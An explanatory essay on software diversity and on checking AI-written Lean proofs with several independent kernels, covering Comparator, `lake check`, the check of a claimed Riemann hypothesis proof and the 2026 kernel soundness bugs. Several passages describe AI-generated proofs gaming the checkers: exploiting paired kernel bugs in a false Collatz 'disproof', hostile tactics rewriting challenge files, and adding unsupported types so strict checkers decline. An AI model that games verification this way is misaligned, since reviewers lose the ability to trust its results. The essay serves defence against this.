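Cai and colleagues first estimate that a group of three versions fails about 15,000 times less often than one version. This estimate is too high because they divide the 57 coincident failures among all 5,984 possible groups of three as if each failure affected only one group, but any pair of versions belongs to 32 groups. Correcting for this reduces the improvement to about 460 times.

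Van der Meulen and Revilla analysed much larger samples from a programming contest website in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (2008), first 36,123 programs written to solve one problem and then 89,402 programs for 60 problems. Van der Meulen's thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), describes how he took each author's first program that was not completely wrong and ran it on several thousand inputs. When the programs were fairly reliable, two programs failed together about 100 times less often than a single program failed. Unreliable programs failed almost independently, but the faults in more reliable ones were more strongly correlated, which may also be a concern for heavily tested proof kernels.

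In the problem van der Meulen studied most closely, a program receives two numbers and must answer a question about all the whole numbers between them. In one analysis, 3,585 programs, about 26%, failed when the first number was larger than the second. Pairing programs written in different languages (C, C++ and Pascal) helped only slightly, even though Pascal programmers made almost none of the loop mistakes that were common in C. The contest programs had at most a few hundred lines, and van der Meulen does not extend his conclusions to larger ones.

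Some evidence also comes from large, mature products. Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2004), in *Fault Diversity among Off-The-Shelf SQL Database Servers*, collected bug reports for four database products and checked whether each bug would also make the other products fail. Very few bugs affected two products, and none affected more than two. In *Fault tolerance via diversity for off-the-shelf products*, Gashi and colleagues (2007) extended the work to later releases of two of the products. These products resemble different proof assistants more closely than student programs do, because their developers worked for years on separate code for separate users. But bug reports include only failures that somebody noticed. If several products gave the same plausible wrong answer, users who compared them would not notice the fault, so such faults are probably underrepresented.

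In several other experiments, the specification was the main source of shared faults. Bishop describes one in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. All seven faults that remained for the final comparison came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements, and two of them affected two programs. In a German experiment on reactor software, only 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, but they made up 10 of the 18 left after acceptance testing, which had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes.

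### Dependent failures can still be rare

Knight and Leveson's data show a large benefit from diversity, although people sometimes cite them as having shown that it does not work, a reading they explicitly rejected. On average across all 351 possible pairs of programs, calculated from their counts of multiple failures, both members of a pair failed on about 13 inputs in a million. That is 36 times the roughly 0.36 that would be expected if failures were independent. A single program failed on about 702 inputs in a million, 54 times as often as both members of a pair failed together.

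Three programs all failed on the same input only about 1.1 times in a million, a further twelvefold improvement. This figure applies when every checker must accept a result. A majority vote among three programs failed more often, about 37 times in a million, because any two failures were enough to make the vote fail.

The table gives the improvement over a single version in each experiment. The figures for pairs count a failure only if both versions fail.

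| Experiment | Average failure rate of one version | Improvement with a pair | Improvement with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch interceptor, 27 versions | 0.0007 | 54 times | 19 times |
| NASA sensors, 20 versions | 0.006 | not reported | 4 to 30 times |
| Iowa and Rockwell flight control | not reported | not reported | 13 times |
| Hong Kong sensors, 34 versions | 0.0014 | 1,370 times | 460 times |
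| Contest programs | varies by problem | about 100 times if reliable | not reported |

These averages are a poor guide to any particular pair. In the interceptor experiment, one program accounted for half of all the failures. Six programs never failed, so the 141 of 351 pairs that included at least one of them had no coincident failures. At the other extreme, someone relying on version 8 would have gained nothing by adding version 20 as a second check.

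Comparing versions also helps engineers find faults before a system goes into service. When researchers ran early versions of the three reactor protection programs side by side and investigated every disagreement, they found 31 of 33 known faults, according to Bishop. The same kind of testing found 18 of 27 faults in the interceptor programs and 123 of 270 in another set of programs. Bishop suggests that the difference is partly due to how detections were counted. In the two less successful experiments, researchers counted a fault only if a majority of versions correctly outvoted the faulty one, so they missed cases in which two wrong versions outvoted a right one. People who compare proof checkers should therefore investigate every disagreement rather than assume the majority is right.

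### When correct versions disagree

Versions can disagree even when none of them is faulty. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that this can happen when versions make decisions by comparing rounded numbers. Suppose a controller must open a valve when the temperature exceeds 100 degrees. One version adds up the sensor readings in one order and gets 100.0000001, while another adds them in a different order and gets 99.9999999. Both results are accurate enough, but only the first version opens the valve, and the two versions' later outputs may differ completely. Three correct versions facing several such decisions could produce three different answers, leaving the voter without a majority.

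Engineers can make the versions vote before each important decision and continue from an agreed value. Bishop gives the example of two trains that need the same track. The system can stop either one, but all the versions must choose the same one, and a separate vote on each signal might mix parts of different plans. But each vote forces the versions to calculate the same intermediate values in the same order, which makes them less diverse. Knight and Leveson dealt with rounding by giving all 27 students the same function for comparing numbers. This was reasonable, but it added a shared component, and the fault with the cosines arose partly because the function limited the precision further.

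Proof checkers mostly avoid this problem because they work with exact symbols and whole numbers. They can still disagree about a valid proof if one runs out of time or memory, but this only causes a false rejection.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aviation authorities require critical aircraft systems to fail less than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible test can show that software meets such a target. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight runs for about 10 billion hours between failures, so engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

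If versions failed independently, testers could measure each one separately and calculate how often they would fail together. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together about once in 90 million hours. Without independence, the same individual rates could produce anything from no such failures to about one every 100 hours.

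Testing whether the versions are independent is just as hard. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. If they were independent, they would fail together only once in 10 billion hours, so the real rate is 1,000 times higher. Yet a 100-year test would probably produce no joint failures, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence for moderately reliable programs, but no experiment of practical length can confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

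A long record of successful use has the same weakness. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an Airbus A330 that landed at Taipei in June 2020. All three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, which disabled the thrust reversers, the ground spoilers and the automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles, and nobody had seen this problem before.

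Mathematicians do not need a checker that fails only once in a billion hours, and they can test checkers much faster than manufacturers can test aircraft. But nobody has a representative sample of the wrong proofs that future AI systems will write. Butler and Finelli did not have to consider this problem, because aircraft manufacturers have a fair idea of what inputs a flight computer will receive. Without a representative sample, even a billion test proofs cannot establish how often a pair of checkers will let a wrong proof through.

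### What aircraft, reactors and railways do

Airbus and Boeing both use dissimilar computers, but neither company claims that the computers fail independently. Ashmore and colleagues describe how the designs differ. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two types of flight control computer, with different manufacturers and processors. Each computer has one channel that controls the aircraft and another that monitors the first. The two channels run different software, so the two types of computer use four programs in all. If the channels disagree by more than a set amount for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. Any one of the computers can fly the aircraft.

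Airbus built each program to the strictest civil standard of the time and treated the differences between them as an additional precaution. During the first 1.5 million flight hours, one A320 lost both computers of one type when the air conditioning failed and a batch of components could not tolerate the heat, and the other type took over. Because the cause was in the hardware, the incident provides little evidence about software faults, but it illustrates the benefit of using two manufacturers.

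Boeing's 777 has three identical flight computers, each containing three different processors that run code from three different compilers. On an earlier project, the 7J7, Boeing had tried to keep its programming teams separate, but they had to ask so many questions about the requirements that the answers destroyed their independence. The 777 therefore relies mostly on its processors and compilers for diversity. For proof checking, the equivalent would be to compile one kernel with several compilers and run it on several kinds of hardware. This would catch a miscompiled comparison but not a mistake in the kernel's own logic.

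Official standards and regulators are similarly cautious. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, notes that developers usually cannot measure how dissimilar two programs are, so they use dissimilarity to supplement the standard's other requirements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that reactor protection systems may need some form of diversity, but warns that versions written from the same requirements may not fail independently. An international group of nuclear regulators calls for an analysis of common-cause software failures across all of a plant's computer-based defences. It also concedes that engineers choose their methods of diversity largely by judgement, with limited support from research.

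Nuclear engineers can vary the means of shutting down a reactor as well as the code. In CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, with no voter combining their outputs. Bishop recommends this kind of functional diversity where it is possible, because two programs written from a wrong requirement will both implement it. For railway signalling, Bishop considers different code a good option, because the requirements are well established and the inputs are simple on-or-off values. In mathematics, the closest equivalent to functional diversity is a second formal statement of the theorem, written by somebody who has not seen the first.

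### How far the comparison holds for checkers

A proof checker has an easier task than a flight computer because it only has to judge a finished proof, and rejecting a proof is always safe. An aircraft's computers must keep flying the aircraft even when their outputs disagree, so designers accept the extra failures of a majority vote. When proof checkers disagree, mathematicians can wait until somebody finds out which one is wrong, then run the repaired checker on every old proof.

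The rules of a formal logic are also more precise than a six-page specification in English, so developers have less to misread. A small kernel may even be free of faults, as six of the interceptor programs appeared to be.

A checker's simple output has one disadvantage. Two checkers that are both wrong about a proof always give the same verdict, since there are only two, while two faulty flight programs may give different numbers and so reveal that something is wrong. Mark Joseph, one of the critics from UCLA, objected that two failing versions defeat a voter only if they give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority answer has also failed, but Joseph had a point if the aim is to avoid wrong answers.

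Proof checker developers are also less isolated than Knight and Leveson's students, who were told not to discuss the work. Many checkers are open source, and their developers read each other's code and learn from each other's bugs, which can spread mistakes as well as remove them.

The largest difference is in the inputs. Knight and Leveson drew theirs at random from what engineers at Boeing considered a realistic mix, and all the failure rates in the table depend on inputs of that kind. An AI that revises a proof until the checkers accept it produces a very different mix. Error masking makes this worse, because a checker accepts a proof only if every step passes. If a proof exploits a soundness bug in one step and contains an ordinary mistake in another, the checker still rejects it, so ordinary mistakes hide many soundness bugs in wrong proofs written by people. An AI that repairs every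 step the checkers reject removes the ordinary mistakes, and all the checkers accept any false step that remains.

Finding an input on which two versions both fail might take little searching. Among the interceptor programs, versions 8 and 20 failed together on 323 of a million random inputs, so someone trying random inputs would expect to find a shared failure after about 3,100 attempts.

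## How several checkers re-examine one formal proof

To check an AI-written proof, Lean users build the code in a sandbox, export the expanded proof to a file, compare its theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, list the axioms it uses, and run the proof through one or more kernels. A tool called Comparator automates most of this, and the Lean Language Reference recommends it for unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

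Buzzard's post on Xena divides checking a formal proof into four questions, which Torres (2026) summarizes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it rely on a bug in the kernel? A person has to answer the first, but programs can answer the others.

### What each step guards against

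The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, wrote Comparator to judge competitions in which language models submit proofs. The user gives it a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a solution file, which contains the same theorem with a proof from someone the user does not trust. For the one-bit cipher, the challenge file would contain the correct definition of `enc` and the statement of `roundtrip`. *Comparator*'s documentation describes what happens next.

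Comparator first builds both files. This is the riskiest step for the owner of the computer, because building the solution runs its tactics. When Buzzard compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he used a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. Comparator's sandbox lets the code read the whole disk but write to almost nothing outside the project's build directory. Compiling the solution beforehand is also unsafe, because the solution could secretly rewrite the challenge file, and Comparator would then compare the theorem with the wrong statement.

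The exporter, lean4export, then writes the expanded definitions and proofs to a text file. Lean normally loads a compiled file by mapping it into memory and following the addresses inside it, so a deliberately damaged file could corrupt the program that loads it. Comparator's developers avoid loading compiled files for this reason. The exported text file contains only data, and a checker can examine each line before using it.

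Comparator next checks that every definition the challenge's statement depends on is exactly the same in the solution. If the AI had changed `enc` to return the message unencrypted, the definitions would differ and Comparator would reject the solution. Comparator would also catch a solution that made `+` stand for multiplication, as in Rute's example, because it compares expanded statements, which no longer contain the notation. It also compares the core definitions that the kernel treats specially, such as those for numbers.

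The match is only as good as the challenge. This can be a problem when a challenge asks the AI to supply a definition as well as a proof. In an example from Lean, a challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, expecting the answer "true" or "false". An AI can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator accepts this, so a person has to review the answer.

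Comparator then checks the list of axioms, which includes any `sorry` or added axiom, and rejects a solution that uses an axiom the user has not permitted. Most Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms: equivalent propositions are equal, one can choose an element from any nonempty type, and related elements become equal in a quotient.

Finally, Comparator replays the solution through the kernel, which rechecks every exported definition and proof from scratch. This catches theorems that the kernel never checked during the build. For example, Lean has a debugging option that skips the kernel, and a hostile tactic might find other ways to record an unproved theorem as proved. The replay still relies on the kernel being correct. If the user also turns on nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, only one of the two kernels needs to be correct.

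### What `lake check` added

For a long time, Lean users who wanted a second kernel had to install it separately, along with a compatible version of the exporter. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in the October 2026 post *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now includes several kernels. The command `lake check`, new in version 4.35.0, exports a project inside a sandbox and replays it through leanchecker, a stripped-down program that contains the official kernel.

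With the option `--paranoid`, the command also runs four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The last two come with machine-checked proofs of correctness. The option also runs a second build of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator, the component that assigns memory to the rest of the program. If something corrupts the memory, this build stops with an error, whereas an ordinary build might carry on and give the wrong verdict. A related command, `lake comparator`, adds the comparison with a challenge file and also has a paranoid mode.

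Users of Metamath, an older proof system, have checked proofs with several verifiers for years. Whenever somebody changes its main library, the project's servers check the whole library with verifiers that different people wrote in different programming languages. This is easier for Metamath than for Lean because Metamath's proof steps consist almost entirely of substituting expressions for variables, and a complete verifier can be a few hundred lines long. A Lean kernel has to handle a much more complicated logic, so writing another one takes far more work.

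### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what this routine can do when there is no other evidence that a proof is correct. Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it on 20 November 2026 as Lean code with a four-page note but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code contained about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. A prose version had run past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the argument.

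Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began checking the code the same day using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The table shows the main results from Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A module is one file of Lean code, and threads are tasks that run in parallel on one machine.

| Finished, 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
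| 16:43 | Build of all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| about 18:17 | Official kernel (leanchecker), on the compiled modules | Accepted all |
| 19:05 | nanoda, on the export | Accepted; 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| 21:19 | con-leche, on the export | Accepted; 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| 21:19 | con-leche's comparison with the challenge | All five main theorems match |
| about 21:55 | lean4lean, on the compiled modules | Accepted all, five of them only after a rerun |

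The five theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four related statements, including its extension to the wider family of Dirichlet L-functions. The challenge file stated all five and imported only Mathlib. It contained 51,692 declarations (definitions, axioms and theorems), while the proof contained nearly 1.5 million.

Sutherland also checked some parts that all the kernels shared. He compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, because a doctored Mathlib could have changed the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis without changing its text. He found 15 axioms in the whole project, all from Lean's core library, and the five theorems used only the three standard ones. His export of the challenge was identical to a copy another group had published.

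By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had reported that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. This makes it very unlikely that a hardware fault or a compromised computer affected Sutherland's results. Volunteers also obtained an identical export by building the code in a sandbox with no network access, which Maier describes as closing a gap from the first day.

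### The runs that had not finished

When Sutherland updated his page at 22:05 that evening, two of the slower checks were still running. The official kernel was replaying the full export in both its ordinary and hardened forms, and `lake comparator` had matched the statements and checked the axioms but had not finished with the kernels. The official kernel uses only one thread for an export, so it could not benefit from the 80 threads that nanoda used on the same machine.

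The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof at 13:55 UTC on 21 November, about 21 hours after Sutherland's build had finished. Their statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. However, Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November, neither the official kernel's runs over the export nor the kernel stage of `lake comparator` had produced a verdict yet. Somebody may have finished a run on another machine, or the statement may have counted the replay of the compiled modules as a check by that kernel. Buzzard had said he was waiting for the Comparator run.

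Later evidence suggests that the official kernel did accept the proof, but it does not show how every run ended. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, written after 25 November, Lean's own kernel accepted it, but this may just repeat the communities' statement. More usefully, Maier mentions that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with earlier Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and that the combined proof passed a full Comparator run. A full run replays everything the theorem depends on, so the official kernel must have accepted Alpöge's proof in that run unless the volunteers assumed the Riemann hypothesis.

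The unfinished export replays would probably have added little, because they use the official kernel, which had already accepted all 175,187 modules on the first evening. A replay would probably repeat any mistake in the kernel's logic. It would help against a compiled file designed to corrupt the program loading it, but Nanoda and con-leche had already covered that possibility, since they read the export.

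### How many separate opinions

By 22 November, five kernels had accepted the proof: the official one, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Maier overstates the independence of the last four by describing them as written independently of Lean's own kernel. Lean4lean derives from the official kernel and, according to de Moura, follows it very closely. Con-ron is an AI translation of con-leche into Rust, so if the translation copied a mistake, both would accept the same wrong proofs.

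The checkers fall into three lineages: the official kernel with lean4lean, con-leche with con-ron, and nanoda on its own. For ordinary programming mistakes, these can fairly be counted as three separate checks, but the number depends on where the mistake is.

| Where the mistake is | Separate opinions | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Logic of a kernel's code | Three | Lean4lean follows the official kernel, and con-ron follows con-leche |
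| Compiler | Three, grouped differently | The official kernel is in C++; lean4lean and con-leche are in Lean; nanoda and con-ron are in Rust |
| Compiled files or export | Two | The official kernel and lean4lean read compiled files; the others read the export |
| Lean's type theory | One | All five kernels implement it |
| Formal statement | One | All five kernels received the same definitions |

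Con-ron is useful mainly for catching compiler errors. Because con-leche has been proved correct, de Moura expects any remaining fault to be in Lean's compiler or in the runtime library that compiled Lean programs use. Rust is very unlikely to have the same fault, so running both programs gives good protection against it. The proof of correctness also helps with the fourth row of the table, because it shows that con-leche cannot accept a false proof if set theory is consistent.

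The Lean Kernel Arena includes 30 corner cases in which a kernel may either accept or reject the proof. Matching results on these cases roughly suggest that two kernels work in similar ways. Con-leche and con-ron match on all 30. The official kernel matches lean4lean on 25 and nanoda on 25, but con-leche on only 18.

These figures are a reason not to count nanoda as fully independent of the official kernel, though they don't prove that anything in nanoda was copied. People who write other kernels want them to accept the same proofs as the official one, so they have a reason to imitate it even in odd cases. Many of the cases also test closely related rules. Of the 12 on which con-leche and the official kernel differ, eight concern the rule that a structure equals the one rebuilt from its parts.

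Some of the checkers also share developers. The Lean FRO maintains the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron, while nanoda and lean4lean began outside it. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, supervised the development of con-leche and also reviews changes to the official kernel, so if he misunderstood a change, the mistake could end up in both. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes his earlier attempt at a safer checker, which started as a modified copy of nanoda. He gave up on that design, but a tool he built for it led towards con-leche.

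Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision and worked on the Riemann proof, and Sutherland used it to run the checks. If Claude misunderstood some rule of Lean's logic, it could in principle write a proof with a false step and a checker that accepts that step. Con-leche's proof of correctness makes this much less likely, because the official kernel checked that proof. The official kernel and nanoda, neither of which Claude wrote, also accepted the Riemann proof.

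After the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche are the most useful checkers to add for catching a mistake in a kernel. Adding lean4lean gives much less protection, although it helps if the C++ compiler introduced an error or if lean4lean's author noticed one while rewriting the code. A new kernel written from a description of the logic, without looking at the existing kernels, would give a fourth lineage.

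### Computing time and memory

Checking a project the size of Mathlib with extra kernels takes little computing time. The table gives the Arena's times for checking the whole library. The Arena calculates them from the number of instructions each program executes, assuming six billion instructions a second, so they exclude any gain from parallel threads.

| Kernel | Processor time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
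| con-ron | 9.6 minutes | 4.2 GB |
| nanoda | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB |
| con-leche | 17.0 minutes | 4.9 GB |
| Official kernel | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| lean4lean | 40.3 minutes | 9.9 GB |

Running all four outside kernels takes about 83 minutes of processor time, two and a half times as much as the official kernel alone. Nanoda and con-leche together take 33 minutes, so adding them roughly doubles the processor time of a check and covers both of the other lineages. Parallel threads shorten the wait, and de Moura reports that con-leche checked Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. The fastest kernel in the Arena, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds of processor time, but `lake check` does not yet include it.

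The Riemann proof's export took up 61.6 gigabytes, about ten times as much as Mathlib's. Sutherland advises having roughly 100 gigabytes of memory to repeat the full check, and Con-leche alone needs about 50. The official kernel had been running for more than a day without a result, although one might expect it to take about six hours on an export of this size, based on Mathlib's figures.

Nanoda also took longer than its Mathlib time would suggest. Nanoda and con-leche are about equally fast on Mathlib, but on this export nanoda used up to 37 hours of processor time, if all 80 threads were busy throughout, while con-leche used at most three and a half. The size of an export is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular kernel will take, and it helps to have a choice of kernels. Someone with only the official kernel and nanoda would have had just one verdict on the export after the first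 evening.

### When a checker declines a proof

A checker can also decline a proof, stopping without a verdict because the file contains something it does not support. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 both declined the Riemann proof because it contained one reflexive inductive type, which they did not support. Members of such a data type can be built from functions that return other members. Sutherland had to build a newer con-leche from source, which took about two minutes.

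Related checkers tend to decline the same proofs. In the Arena, con-leche and con-ron both decline the export of Amazon's Cedar, while the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean accept it. A user who relied on those two checkers for extra assurance about Cedar would get none.

A checker can decline to judge a proof without causing harm as long as users count acceptances. If they only look for rejections, an AI could add an unusual data type that the strictest checkers do not support, so that only weaker ones judge the proof. A safer rule is to decide in advance which checkers must accept the proof and treat a missing verdict as a failure until somebody resolves it.

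Time limits can have a similar effect. Lean4lean stopped on five modules of the Riemann proof because they exceeded its default step limit, and all five passed once Sutherland raised it. In the Arena, lean4lean wrongly rejects a large valid proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, possibly for the same reason. Such rejections take time to investigate, which for the Riemann proof meant reading five error messages among 175,187 results.

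### Keeping the checkers up to date

Lean changes between versions, so running several checkers on one proof also requires compatible versions of the proof, the exporter and each kernel. Alpöge wrote his proof for Lean 4.33.1. The lean4lean that came with Lean 4.36.0 could not read the 4.36.0 core library because a definition it needed was missing, so Sutherland used a copy built with the older Lean.

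The Lean FRO is simplifying the rules that its kernel implements, partly to make other kernels easier to write. Each change must also be made in the outside kernels, and for con-leche, Breitner must repair the proof of correctness as well. The Arena lists 36 checkers, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX, but 11 of them did not finish checking Mathlib. Several of the others, judging by their names, seem to be variants of the same program. A few maintained checkers are therefore more useful than a long list.

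Each new version of the proof needs new checks. The Lean community began shortening Alpöge's code as soon as it came out. Dehaye (2026) reports in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that volunteers cut it from 17.5 million lines to 13.7 million, and that Anthropic then used Claude to produce a version of about 478,000 lines. Contributors merged more than 6,000 changes in a week and up to 460 in an hour, or about one every eight seconds. Even con-leche, which took just over three minutes to check the original proof, could not check every change separately at that rate.

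Sutherland also built and checked the shorter proof, in both forms that Anthropic released. It uses a different version of Mathlib, and Artificial Wasteland quotes him as saying that nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. The theorems are worded identically, but their meaning depends on Mathlib's definitions, some of which had changed. The verdicts on the original proof therefore do not automatically apply to the shorter one.

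De Moura mentions a larger project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. At the Riemann proof's ratio of about 3.5 kilobytes of export per line, a billion lines would produce a file of about 3.5 terabytes. He says outside kernels cannot currently handle projects of this size and need a more compact file format and a way to recheck only the parts that have changed. Rechecking only the changes would save a great deal of work, but users would also have to trust the record of what each kernel had already accepted.

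People often don't run existing checks, even on proofs of ordinary size. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. On 12 November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet tested that code systematically, although he had no reason to think it would fail.

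## Checker bugs that a second checker caught or missed

A second kernel helps only if it rejects some of the wrong proofs that the first accepts. In 2026 several people used AI to search proof checkers for soundness bugs, and the bugs they found give some idea of how often this happens.

In March, Tristan Stérin's AI-assisted search found seven soundness bugs in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. The bugs in nanoda and lean4lean posed little danger to anyone who also ran the official kernel, which would presumably have rejected a proof that relied on them. Lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, so its bug suggests that rewriting a program can introduce new bugs as well as copy existing ones.

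The official kernel had bugs too, but this search missed them. By the end of August, Lean's developers had fixed at least seven, as many as Stérin had found in Rocq. Patrick Hulin found one of them in July with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile tactic could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if the tactic ran in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), such a tactic already had more direct ways to get a false theorem accepted. Comparator users were safe because Comparator exports the proof and replays it separately. Lean's developers released the fix on 22 July, and a more serious bug became known within a week.

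### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. The conjecture is that the procedure always reaches 1. People have tested a huge number of starting values without finding an exception, so a disproof would be major news.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code on 28 July to a small proof of "false", which no consistent logic can prove, and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day.

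The "disproof" relied on two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain nested data types, whose members can contain lists or similar collections of other members. Nanoda checked that part but failed to check a name in a different kind of expression. Both bugs were in the programs rather than in Lean's logic, so a correct kernel would have rejected the proof.

Running two checkers usually protects against bugs in both if the bugs are unrelated. If a proof contains one false step for each bug, each checker rejects the step designed for the other. The official kernel's bug was unusual because the kernel never inspected one expression, and the AI's proof put an expression in that place that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the nature of this bug made such combinations possible. A check that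 a kernel skips entirely can therefore be more dangerous than one it gets slightly wrong, because a proof can use the unchecked expression to exploit bugs in other checkers.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug separately, and nanoda's developers had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report. The latest nanoda would therefore probably have rejected the "disproof" on the day Kumar published it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that AI models had recently become strong enough to find this kind of bug, which would explain why both bugs surfaced in the same month.

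If the model had read the report, users could have protected themselves by updating nanoda promptly. If it found both bugs itself, updating is a weaker defence, because the next model may find an unreported bug.

Lean4lean would not have caught the bug, because its code for these data types is a port of the official kernel's and had the same bug. Running the official kernel, lean4lean and a week-old version of nanoda would presumably have shown all three accepting a false theorem. Comparator could not have caught the error with the official kernel alone, because the bug survives export. After the incident, the Lean FRO made the online version of Comparator run nanoda by default and began tracking nanoda's updates daily.

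### The other bugs of July and August

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, which led to six fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies three of the faults as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them.

Another release followed on 21 August, and de Moura published a second postmortem three days later. The table, based on the release notes and the first postmortem, lists the seven soundness bugs in the kernel and one in Lean's runtime. The third column is about people who used Comparator with only the official kernel.

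| Fixed | Fault | Comparator, official kernel only | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check on one kind of definition | Safe | Not reported | Not reported |
| 28 July | Missing check on nested data types (the Collatz bug) | Vulnerable | Did not have the bug | Had the bug |
| By 1 August | Fault in the module system | Safe | Caught it | Not reported |
| By 1 August | Clash with names the kernel uses internally | Safe | Caught it | Not reported |
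| By 1 August | Failure to recognize some possible propositions | Vulnerable | Caught it | Not reported |
| 21 August | Equality verdicts that depended on earlier comparisons | Not reported | Caught it | Not reported |
| 21 August | Wrong test for whether an expression is a proposition | Not reported | Accepted the false proof | Believed not to have the bug |
| 21 August | Overflow in a memory counter | Not reported | Not affected | Not reported |

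The bug in equality verdicts came from an attempt to save time. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) explains that the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal without comparing them. Because the kernel's comparison sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions, its verdict on A and C could depend on which comparisons it had made earlier. Selsam reported the bug, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different false proofs that exploited it. Nanoda rejects both proofs, and so does lean-inductive-models, a new checker by Breitner.

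The other kernel bug of 21 August is the clearest case of a coincident failure. Lean has special rules for what a proof can reveal, so the kernel must determine whether an expression is a proposition. In unusual cases, its test returned "no" when it should have reported an error. Nanoda accepted the same false proof, probably because it had the same fault. Lean's developers believed that lean4lean did not. They had to fix the bug twice because another file in the official kernel contained a copy of the faulty test.

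The August case is the reverse of the Collatz case, in which lean4lean shared the official bug and an up-to-date nanoda did not. Anyone who added only one of these outside kernels would have missed one of the two bugs. A port like lean4lean is usually a poor second check on the original's logic, but it seems to have been the better choice in August.

The last fault in the table was in Lean's runtime, not its logic. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory to determine when to free it. This counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and an attacker could turn the resulting memory corruption into a proof of "false". Machines that check very large proofs easily have that much memory. The same release updated GMP, the library Lean uses to calculate with very large numbers, because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases. A kernel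 with a different runtime and number library avoids both problems, even if it implements the same rules.

Another false proof, from September, could be detected without a second kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a security company's very short fake proof, which exploited a bug in Lean's runtime, not in the kernel's rules. The proof used native evaluation, so an extra axiom appeared in the list of axioms that Lean prints on request. Anyone who compared that list with the three standard axioms would have noticed it.

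### Did the second checker work?

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. He adds that users need current versions of both. His conclusion is reasonable for the official kernel's bug, which nanoda did not share. Needing two bugs would be more reassuring if wrong proofs ran into bugs by chance, but the AI's proof combined the two. Users with the latest nanoda were probably safe, though only because somebody had reported its bug in time.

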